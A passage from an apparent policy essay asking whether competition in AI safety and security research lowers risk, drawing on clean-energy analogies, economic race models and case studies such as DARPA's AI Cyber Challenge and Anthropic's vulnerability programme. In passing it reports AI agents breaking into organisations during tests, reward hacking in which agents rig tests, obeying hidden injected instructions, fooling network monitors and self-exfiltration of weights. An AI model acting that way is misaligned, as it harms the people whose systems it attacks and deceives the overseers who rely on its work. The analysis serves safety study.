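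That is probably too pessimistic, because most of the ten couldn't keep going if others objected. The Salata Institute's *New paper* summarises work by Joshua Horton, Wake Smith and David Keith, who find that only the United States and China could continue despite objections. If each of those two has the same 10 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent. A country acting alone would also pay tens of billions of dollars a year and risk sanctions or even military strikes, while the benefits would be uncertain and shared with the whole world. SRM360 therefore expects a willing country to look for partners, and the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control.

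These are good reasons to expect fewer reckless deployments, but they are less reassuring about a deliberate race, since the two remaining countries are already the main rivals in clean energy and AI. No binding international rules restrict them. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on the subject and adopted neither. More than 500 academics want governments to prohibit solar geoengineering altogether, according to The Ecologist's *Weaponising solar geoengineering*.

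Solar geoengineering resembles frontier AI more than it resembles solar panels, because it masks the hazard, can fail globally and has military uses. So even when a technology has a good purpose, whether a race to build it is dangerous depends on what it does and who can misuse it.

### Protective technologies first

Governments and charities can try to change which technologies arrive first. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues propose delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and advancing those that reduce it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed the idea in 2002 and returned to it in *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandbrink and colleagues use low-emission technologies as their model and suggest the approach may be particularly promising for AI and synthetic biology.

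In the formula, they would raise $p$ where $s$ is positive and lower it where $s$ is negative. If $s$ is 3, a prize that raises $p$ from 0 to 3 brings effort up to the joint best. If $s$ is −1, a rule that cuts $p$ from 5 to below 1 stops the race.

Sandberg, who co-wrote the proposal, distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies, such as carbon capture for coal plants, modify the risky technology. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, reduce the harm without changing the basic technology. Substitutes, such as solar power, provide the same benefit with less risk.

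His requirements overlap with several of the seven conditions. A protective technology should act directly on the problem, have effects that are easy to assess, and spread widely. He adds that research works best when it improves an existing technical core. Solar power fit this requirement better than AI safety does, because engineers could keep improving a panel that already worked, while nobody yet has a reliable method for keeping a very powerful AI system under control.

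The main difference is that differential technology development can rely on a few funders who care about the risk, while a helpful race depends on rivals who may not care about it at all. Sandberg doubts that rivalry is enough. He notes that competition and shared visions can motivate people but were rarely strong enough on their own in green technology. The history of solar panels supports him, because governments paid for much of the early demand and many of the factories.

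However, a protective technology may need only a few funders. The unilateralist's curse is helpful when the action is good, because the technology can go ahead even if most potential backers wrongly reject it. If ten funders each have an independent 20 per cent chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one supports it is 89 per cent.

The approach also depends on knowing which technologies are protective. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it in their stealth bomber project. Sandberg accepts that predictions about how a technology will be used often fail, but thinks some are easy. For example, quantum computers will be able to break most of today's encryption, so companies and governments are hurrying to adopt encryption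 that can withstand them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that some future technologies will be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against, and points out that defences would have to work in every relevant area. A world with excellent protection against cyberattacks and none against engineered viruses would still be in great danger. This is a strong objection to relying on defence alone, but a weaker one to funding defences alongside other measures, since stopping some attacks still helps.

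Delaying the dangerous technology is usually the harder half of the plan. Sandberg finds that bans tend to fail when people badly want a technology and can develop it in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor. Bans work better when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment. Frontier AI is a mixed case, because many people want it but training the most capable systems takes enormous data centres.

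A race to build protective technology slows the race to build dangerous technology only if the two technologies compete for the same customers. Solar farms take sales from coal plants, but most safety and defensive tools for AI work alongside frontier systems, so a company that buys better protection may also buy more AI.

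## Could competition in AI safety research lower risk?

A bank choosing between two AI systems will prefer the one that follows instructions and doesn't invent figures, so AI companies already have a commercial reason to compete on some kinds of safety. This lowers the shared risk only if companies also compete to reduce dangers that customers don't pay to avoid, and don't use each safety advance to justify building something riskier.

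Some safety researchers look for ways to train models to follow people's intentions. Others inspect a model's internals to work out what it is computing, which is called interpretability, and others write tests for dangerous behaviour, such as lying or helping someone make a weapon. All of this work meets some of the seven conditions for a helpful race but not others.

| Condition | Training models to follow intentions | Inspecting internals | Testing for dangerous behaviour |
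|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the hazard | Partly, when a safer model takes the place of a less safe one | No, but it can show what to fix | No, but it can lead a developer to stop a release |
| Buyers want it anyway | Yes for everyday faults, hardly for rare disasters | A little | Some, mainly developers, insurers and regulators |
| Spillovers | Large if published | Large if published, but users need access to a model's internals | Large, because tests are easy to copy |
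| A rival's gain protects you | Yes, if the rival uses it | Only if the rival acts on it | Only if the rival acts on it |
| Measurable quality | Good for common faults, poor for hidden ones | Poor | Poor, because nobody knows what a test misses |
| Local failures | Usually | Usually | Less so, because a blind spot in a popular test misleads everyone who uses it |
| Low dual use | No, an obedient model also obeys criminals | Partly, since insight into models also helps to improve them | Partly, since a test of dangerous skills can guide someone who wants them |

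Of the kinds of AI safety research, training seems most like solar power, because customers want models that follow instructions and a safer model can replace a less safe one. Inspecting or testing a model lowers risk only if the developer responds to a bad result by changing the model or holding it back.

### The race to the top

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, no other AI company had a comparable policy setting out which safeguards it would need for more dangerous models. Anthropic (2026) recalls that it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them. It hoped rivals would introduce similar policies, which would become industry standards and perhaps inform laws. This works only if someone rewards the company that is ahead on safety. That could be customers, employees who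 would rather work for a careful company, or lawmakers who trust it more.

Rivals copied Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have adopted such a framework since 2023. Some companies also built filters like those Anthropic uses to block requests for help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

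This is largely Anthropic's account of its own influence, and other pressures pushed companies the same way. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Companies that published them for that reason weren't necessarily competing with Anthropic. The filters are better evidence than the documents, because a filter costs money to run and sometimes turns away legitimate customers.

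The most demanding safety promises were the hardest to keep. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic gave up its general pledge to pause, and OpenAI had already allowed itself to adjust its safeguards in response to a less careful rival. Many of Anthropic's aims are now public goals on which it will grade itself, rather than hard commitments. Anthropic says that one company may be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone, and that governments have moved slowly. It also found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory trials haven't resolved this uncertainty, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the trials end.

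GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. But companies that copy a leader's stronger safety policies may also copy weaker ones, and GovAI worries that rivals will use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own.

Clean energy has no close equivalent of this reversal. Once engineers know how to make a cheaper solar panel, the knowledge survives even if the company that discovered it leaves the industry. Safety discoveries last in the same way, but a company can withdraw a pledge overnight, so a race to make discoveries should be harder to reverse than a race to make pledges.

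### Who is ahead on safety?

A race to the top also needs a way to tell who is leading. Buyers can check a solar panel's efficiency with instruments, but AI developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A good score may not show that a model has the quality the benchmark is meant to measure.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on general tests, then checked how closely the models' safety scores followed it. On many safety benchmarks, the two rose together. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and announce its higher safety score as progress on safety without having done any safety research, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

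The higher score may still reflect a real improvement, since a more capable model may well make fewer mistakes. But if companies win customers by topping such a benchmark, competition in safety just adds to competition in capability.

Researchers have since built tests that separate the two better. MASK, a benchmark that Ren and others published in 2025, tests for deception, meaning that a model says something it knows to be false. A model can't pass just by knowing more facts. Researchers can also measure how much a training method improves a fixed starting model, as the study described next does.

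A benchmark can also miss the worst behaviour. After its models broke into three organisations during tests, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. The new tests should help with this fault, but Anthropic discovered it only through an accident.

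### AI systems as safety researchers

Where a good test exists, AI systems can already do much of the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported using AI to try to fix ten common faults in AI models, including deception, flattery, inventing facts and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. They worked in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic and used its Claude Opus 4.8 model.

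For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results, then trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. The agents shared their scores and code, but they could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or see the test questions. A separate AI monitor checked their code for cheating.

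Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.91 closes 85 per cent of its gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark. Closing 80 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth would give an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

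The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults. The best methods also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Companies that compete on a single headline score may therefore improve that score without improving much else.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

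The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. A fairer reading is that agents can try far more methods than people can, when they can test which ones work.

The study provides much less evidence about faults that nobody can measure. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because public benchmarks for them exist. The harder problem is scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that are smarter than the people checking them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to use AI agents on that problem. If people can't recognise a wrong answer, they may mistake an agent's errors for progress.

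Automation could still make safety research spread more like solar technology. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about 4 dollars an hour, so five agents for 48 hours cost less than 1,000 dollars, not counting the chips used for training. Many universities and smaller companies could afford that. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a similar agent that reduces a model's flattery, political bias and vulnerability to some tricks for making it break its rules. The code is public, so any rival can use it.

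However, the same setup of agents, scores and repeated attempts could improve a model's hacking skills if a developer swapped in a hacking benchmark. Cheaper automated research therefore speeds up both safety and capability work, and its net effect depends on what companies use it for.

### When safer systems invite more risk

Even a real safety advance can lead people to take more risk. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. This response is called risk compensation, and it is the counterpart of the rebound effect in energy.

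In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the model of two competing states described earlier, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making a technology safer. In an invented example, a state can deploy either a cautious version of a technology, which wins the race half the time and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, or a powerful version, which wins 70 per cent of the time. As before, victory is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's victory 1 minus the enmity between the states.

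| Chance that the powerful version causes a disaster | Risk the state takes if enmity is 0.5 | Risk the state takes if enmity is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% (cautious version) | 1% (cautious version) |
| 20% | 1% (cautious version) | 20% (powerful version) |
| 10% | 10% (powerful version) | 10% (powerful version) |
| 0.5% | 0.5% (powerful version) | 0.5% (powerful version) |

When enmity is 0.5, research that halves the danger of the powerful version, from 20 to 10 per cent, raises the actual risk from 1 to 10 per cent, because the state had been avoiding that version and now finds the gamble worthwhile. When enmity is 0.9, the state was already taking that gamble, so the same research halves the risk. In both columns, the danger eventually becomes so small that the state is safer than at the start.

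The full model follows the same pattern. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, the leader and the laggard both wait, and if they draw level they choose a less powerful version. *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives autonomous weapons as a possible example. Major powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, but they might go ahead after a modest improvement in reliability, while serious risks remain.

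This implies that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a small safety advance until they have made a larger one. The advice applies only where competitors are holding back out of caution. If they are already deploying the most powerful systems they can build, withholding a safety method leaves those systems more dangerous. Withholding safety research also prevents developers from learning from each other's work.

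Safety advances that raise total risk may be rare. Modeling Cooperation, a group that has built an interactive version of a related model, finds that competition can cancel the benefit of a safety advance, but that the advance raises total risk only if it works at every level of performance and the race has a particular mathematical form. The group considers this highly unlikely in practice. It also points out that a company already pushing performance as far as it practically can is unable to respond to better safety by taking more risk.

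### Spending more on safety in a race

Gan finds a partial loss, not a reversal. Each of his three laboratories normally uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research. He then makes all three use more.

| Share of computing power for safety | Share for capability research in a race | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
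| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The laboratories become safer but also race faster. At the highest safety share, they spend everything else on capability research and leave nothing for customers, which is possible only because the model doesn't count customers' payments. Gan also assumes that safety research has diminishing returns. Half of what researchers learn needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so five times as much computing power speeds up learning by only 62 per cent.

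Gan also considers what happens if safety research becomes more productive without costing more, as automation might allow. If laboratories learned 25 per cent more from it each month and kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they speed up, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. With larger productivity gains, speeding up likewise cancels between a quarter and about a third of the benefit.

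When safety research is more productive, the laboratories speed up because there is less danger left that another month of waiting could remove. But they also speed up when research is less productive. If it yields a quarter less knowledge than in the baseline, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile, and the laboratories spend 95 per cent of their computing power on capability.

These figures depend on Gan's illustrative inputs, but in his model speed matters much more than the share of computing power devoted to safety. Laboratories that race and devote 25 per cent of their computing power to safety face about nine times the risk of laboratories that follow a common rule and devote 5 per cent.

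### Raising the threshold or lowering the hazard

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* seems to contradict these results, because faster safety progress makes its two firms more willing to slow down. In the earlier example, racing firms gained one unit of capability a year, the safety threshold rose by half a unit, and the hazard was the same at any distance above the threshold. The firms raced if that hazard was below 5 per cent a year, paced along the threshold if it was above 20 per cent, and could do either in between. If the threshold rises by three quarters of a unit a year instead, the two limits fall to 2.5 and 10 per cent. Lasting restraint is now possible at a hazard of 4 per cent, and racing is no longer an equilibrium at 15 per cent. The firms have less reason to break away because racing now gains them only a quarter of a unit a year over pacing.

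Fast safety progress doesn't always end racing, however. If the hazard starts at zero and grows gradually with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Racing firms then stay close to the threshold, where the danger is small, for a long time.

The models differ mainly in what a safety advance does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the capability firms can reach without danger, so they give up less by holding back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it makes a dangerous deployment less likely to end badly, so firms risk less by gambling. The distinction matters even within Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a lower hazard above the threshold favours racing. In the original example, an advance that cut the hazard from 22 to 4 per cent a year would turn two firms that pace safely into two that race for ever.

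Real safety research probably does some of both. A method that let developers rule out a certain kind of failure in any system below a known capability would raise the threshold. A filter that catches nine out of ten dangerous requests lowers the hazard, but it may also encourage a company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

The models also make different assumptions about who produces safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, and nobody pays for it. Their result therefore shows how faster safety progress would affect a race, but not whether competition would speed up that progress. In Gan's model, laboratories do pay for safety, but he fixes the share they spend on it, and they can't react to one another's speed.

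### The safety tax

Whether companies would choose to pay depends on how much performance they have to give up. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. With slightly simplified symbols, a firm's performance $p$ and safety $s$ are

$$p = B X_p^{\,b} \qquad\qquad s = A X_s^{\,a}\, p^{-\theta}$$

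Here $X_p$ and $X_s$ are the computing power that goes to performance and to safety, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. $a$ and $b$ measure how well safety and performance respond to more computing power. The safety tax, $\theta$, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it gets stronger. If it is zero, strength makes no difference, and if it is negative, stronger systems are easier to make safe. The odds that a firm avoids causing a disaster are $s$ to 1.

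A firm that doubles its spending on both safety and performance multiplies $s$ by $2^{\,a-\theta b}$. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5 and the firm starts with 9 to 1 odds of avoiding a disaster, or a 10 per cent chance of causing one. If the safety tax $\theta$ is 2, doubling both raises that chance to about 14 per cent, because the extra performance creates danger faster than the extra safety work removes it. If the safety tax is 0.5, the chance falls to about 8.5 per cent.

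Jensen and colleagues find that when firms are identical, more expensive computing power makes them safer only if $\theta$ is greater than $a/b$, which equals 1 in this example. Otherwise, cheaper chips improve safety. Solar power is different because cheaper silicon and factories nearly always help the climate.

In the model, a large enough subsidy to one firm makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the firm can prioritize safety. But a smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely, even if it goes to a firm that is somewhat more careful than the others, because its rivals may cut back on safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of numbers, so they call these findings robust observations rather than mathematical proofs.

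Nobody has measured $\theta$ for frontier AI, and it probably varies from one danger to another. Jensen and colleagues suggest that it is low for self-driving cars, because few people would buy one that crashed often. The tax could be high for an AI system that behaves perfectly for its customers but might help someone make a pathogen. Every safeguard against that danger costs the company something, and most customers wouldn't notice if it were missing.

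### The closest match to clean energy

Solar power spread once it cost less than coal, so the closest equivalent in AI safety should be work with a safety tax near or below zero. The best candidates are training methods that fix common, measurable faults without making a model less capable. Customers want these fixes, and when one company publishes a fix, rivals can copy it to make their own models safer.

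Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people measure success instead of doing what they want, is a promising example. A programmer who asks an agent to repair software has no use for one that rigs the tests to make the software seem to work. The same fault can be dangerous on a larger scale, and METR's findings suggest that it led to the attack on Hugging Face. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced reward hacking in a small model, but a frontier system may find loopholes that no benchmark covers. Resistance to instructions hidden in documents is another promising example, because a company whose agent obeys an attacker suffers immediately.

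Competition to fix such faults could lower the shared risk even among companies that care only about profit. But the fixes also make AI agents more useful, so companies will sell more of them and trust them with more important work. If Gan's figures are a rough guide, companies would lose between a quarter and a third of the safety benefit by moving faster, similar to the 30 per cent lost to rebound in the earlier solar example. That would still be a good result, but the loss could be much larger for a danger that currently stops companies from releasing a system.

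Interpretability, scalable oversight and tests for rare disasters are more like early solar power, when panels were expensive and few people wanted them, than like clean energy today. Governments or charities would have to create the demand, much as Germany did by paying for solar electricity. Germany could pay for each unit of electricity a panel delivered, but governments have no comparable way to measure how well researchers understand a model. They could offer prizes for finding faults secretly planted in a model, though a method that finds planted faults may not find natural ones.

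## Could competition in AI security lower risk?

AI security can mean using AI to find and fix flaws in software, or protecting AI models from theft. Rivals run much of the same software, so a fix by one can protect the others, much as a cheaper solar panel helps buyers everywhere. Protecting a model from theft mainly benefits its owner, and could either slow down or speed up a race.

Software flaws and model theft both affect the dangers of frontier AI. Someone who uses an AI system to attack a power grid needs flaws in the grid's software, just as OpenAI's agents needed flaws to get into Hugging Face. A thief could use a stolen model without any of the developer's filters.

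The seven conditions for a helpful race fit software repair better than they fit protection from theft:

| Condition | Repairing software | Protecting models from theft |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the hazard | Yes, a repair removes an existing flaw | Partly, it prevents dangerous copies but leaves the original |
| Buyers want it anyway | Yes, if attacks cost them money | Yes, developers want to protect their investment |
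| Spillovers | Large for shared code | Some, if developers share their methods |
| A rival's gain protects you | Yes, if you run the same code and install the repair | Yes against criminals, but it also protects the rival's lead |
| Measurable quality | Good for finding flaws, worse for repairs | Poor, because a theft may go unnoticed |
| Local failures | Often, but a flaw in popular code affects many users | No, because nobody can recall a stolen copy |
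| Low dual use | Yes for repairs, no for the tools that find flaws | Mostly, but secrecy can also hide a dangerous project |

### How one repair protects many rivals

Anyone may read, use and change open-source software, and companies all over the world build their products on the same packages. One such package, the encryption library wolfSSL, runs on billions of devices. If a team in Texas finds a flaw in a package, it can send a fix to the people who maintain it, often volunteers. A factory in Guangdong that uses the package then gets the fix free with its next update.

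The benefit of repairing a flaw in shared software is spread across so many companies that each has too little reason to pay for the repair. Suppose a flaw costs each of 1,000 companies $1,000 a year, and finding and repairing it costs $20,000. A repair would save them $1 million in total in the first year, but no single company would spend $20,000 to save $1,000 a year. The owner of proprietary software has more reason to pay for repairs because it can charge for security, but its repairs protect only its own customers.

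### The AI Cyber Challenge

A prize can supply the missing reward. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams competed to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025.

The organisers copied real open-source projects and planted flaws in them, mostly new ones so that AI models couldn't have seen the answers in training. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems worked for about 143 hours, and that each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for AI models. The scoring rewarded useful repairs rather than long lists of suspected flaws. A repair earned up to six points, while proof that a flaw existed earned at most two. Late submissions earned less, and teams that submitted many wrong answers lost points.

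The teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Repairs took 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37 per cent of the flaws and repaired 25 per cent.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first reported that they found 18 and repaired 11, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 found and 12 repaired. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers who later checked the results reproduced 27 issues. But some of these were not security problems by the projects' own standards.

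DARPA put the average cost at 152 dollars per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be a proof, a repair, a correct judgement on someone else's report or a correct grouping of these, so 152 dollars is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent 359,000 dollars in total, or about 8,300 dollars for each planted flaw that at least one of them repaired. One good team would probably need less, since the seven duplicated each other's work, but these figures exclude the engineers' salaries.

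Repairs were also harder to judge than the totals suggest. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI tools the planted flaws and asked experts to read the repairs that passed every automatic test. The experts rejected 38 per cent of one tool's repairs and 46 per cent of the other's. Some of the rejected repairs stopped a crash without removing its cause, and one made an image program draw the wrong colours at the edges. The winner and runner-up did better, but about 16 per cent of the winner's submitted repairs and 21 per cent of the runner-up's were wrong. A competition that relied only on automatic tests would reward some bad repairs.

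All seven finalists released their systems as open source, so others can use and improve them. DARPA then offered more prizes for work on real software, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 further flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. One system, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers have fixed 36 of them, Woeste reports.

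Operators of critical infrastructure have been much slower to adopt the systems. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them by May 2026. Some operators didn't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, and others thought their own staff were good enough. Operators that use common open-source packages can still benefit by installing repairs made elsewhere.

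### More flaws than people can repair

AI companies started larger programmes in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, so that they could search their own code for flaws. They found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

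OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, under which the security company Trail of Bits, runner-up in DARPA's contest, works with open-source maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company found hundreds of bugs in the first week and submitted 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects. Two rival laboratories are therefore paying to repair code that both of them and everyone else can use. Both also benefit from advertising what their models can do, and most of these numbers come from the companies themselves.

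Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By late May, its results for the most serious flaws were as follows:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The model rated as high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Only 14 per cent were known to have been repaired, partly because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic probably missed some repairs. But maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that used another Anthropic model on their own code repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they didn't have to go through volunteers.

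Competition to find more flaws does little good when maintainers already can't keep up with repairs. If AI tools report 100 flaws a month and maintainers can repair 40, the backlog grows by 60 a month. Doubling the reports to 200 makes the backlog grow by 160 a month without making anyone safer. Competition to check reports, write correct repairs and get them installed would be much more useful.

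### Attackers can use the same skill

The main difference between software security and solar power is that a tool for finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, while a solar panel replaces the same amount of coal power whoever owns it. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. Defenders were also using the model to find flaws.

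Whether better tools help attackers or defenders more depends partly on how much both sides already invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), whose argument *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises, find that more investment by both sides helps attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. In the simplest version of their model, software has $N$ flaws. Attackers find $A$ of them, and defenders independently find $D$ and repair them at once. The number of flaws that attackers can use is, on average,

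$$S = A\left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

If there are 100 flaws and both sides improve at the same rate, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, attackers and defenders mostly find different flaws, so better tools give attackers more flaws to use. Once defenders find more than half of all flaws, attackers start to have fewer left to use. If both sides use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders because they repair the flaws they know about.

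The more hopeful outcomes in the table depend on assumptions that may not hold. Programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, so defenders may never come close to finding them all. Defenders also have to invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that attackers gain if companies don't spend on defence, and the slow uptake by infrastructure operators suggests that many won't, at least not quickly.

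*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a less hopeful model, in which defenders' early advantage can shrink as they invest more. Attackers' AI can both strengthen attacks and weaken the defenders' AI, and the second effect grows as defenders rely more on AI. This problem seems more relevant to AI that watches a network for intruders than to repairs, because an attacker may learn to fool a monitor, while a correct repair removes the flaw permanently.

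*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that trying to shift the balance towards defence is more useful than asking which side it favours. Software offers more room for this than some other fields because developers can send out updates, which they can't do for the human immune system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

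### Who gains first?

Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, but defenders are safe only after someone has written a fix and they have installed it. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to fix on average. By convention, researchers keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix is ready, so that users have time to update. Old industrial equipment may take much longer to update, or may be impossible to update.

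AI companies can give defenders a head start by restricting who may use their best models. In May 2026, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of models like Mythos Preview. In June, it offered access to about 150 more organisations, subject to security conditions.

A head start helps only if defenders make repairs before attackers get similar tools. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws and defenders repair 100 a week. If a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards after ten weeks, all the flaws have been repaired, but if it does so after six, 400 are still open. The race to build frontier AI can therefore undo some of the benefit of the race to repair software, because it brings the rival's release forward. Anthropic expected many companies to have similarly capable models soon.

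Restricted access also favours large organisations that already have security teams. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used package may receive many reports of flaws but no access to a model that could help fix them. Anthropic plans to expand its programme with the United States and allied governments, so companies in rival countries will probably benefit mainly through repairs to open-source code. A government with early access might keep a flaw secret and use it for spying, which would leave everyone who uses the software exposed, including its own citizens.

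The systems from DARPA's contest are open to everyone, including small companies, rival countries and criminals. They are also much cheaper to run than the laboratories' models. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on a laboratory's model without noticing, though his firm makes one of the cheaper systems. Open tools may be safer to release than frontier models if attackers already have something as good, but that becomes harder to judge as the tools improve.

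The case for competition is strongest if developers share repairs widely but are more careful about sharing tools that find flaws. Wider use of repairs lowers risk, as it does with solar panels, while wider use of the tools may raise it, as with frontier AI. Governments could encourage this approach by paying for correct repairs that people install and paying maintainers to check them, instead of paying for each flaw found.

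### Protecting models from theft

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and producing them accounts for most of the cost of building the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Someone who stole the weights could therefore run the model cheaply, with no filters or monitoring.

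AI companies have a commercial reason to prevent theft of their models, because a thief could sell the same product without paying to develop it. But they have much less reason to consider the harm a thief might do to other people. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts and concluded that adequate protection might require far more investment than companies seemed likely to make.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a study it co-wrote, describes 38 distinct ways to steal weights and five levels of security. Level 1 is meant to withstand amateurs, level 3 criminal groups and disloyal employees, and level 5 a state that has made the company a top target. In *Security*, a talk at an event by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were between levels 2 and 3, with a few reaching parts of level 4. Laboratories don't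 publish their levels, so outsiders can't easily confirm this.

Better protection slows research, because researchers work faster when they can copy a model freely and connect it to other systems. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that security teams at AI laboratories want stronger protection but try not to slow development. The SL5 Task Force is working on a standard for level 5 that any company could adopt, so that each company would not have to work out how to reach that level alone. The same protection could also help stop an AI system from copying itself out of its developer's control.

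Protecting one model does less good if anyone can download another that is nearly as capable. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most known frontier models from China are "open weight", meaning their developers publish the weights. Better security at an American developer then prevents only the misuse that requires capabilities the public models lack.

### Does better protection slow a race?

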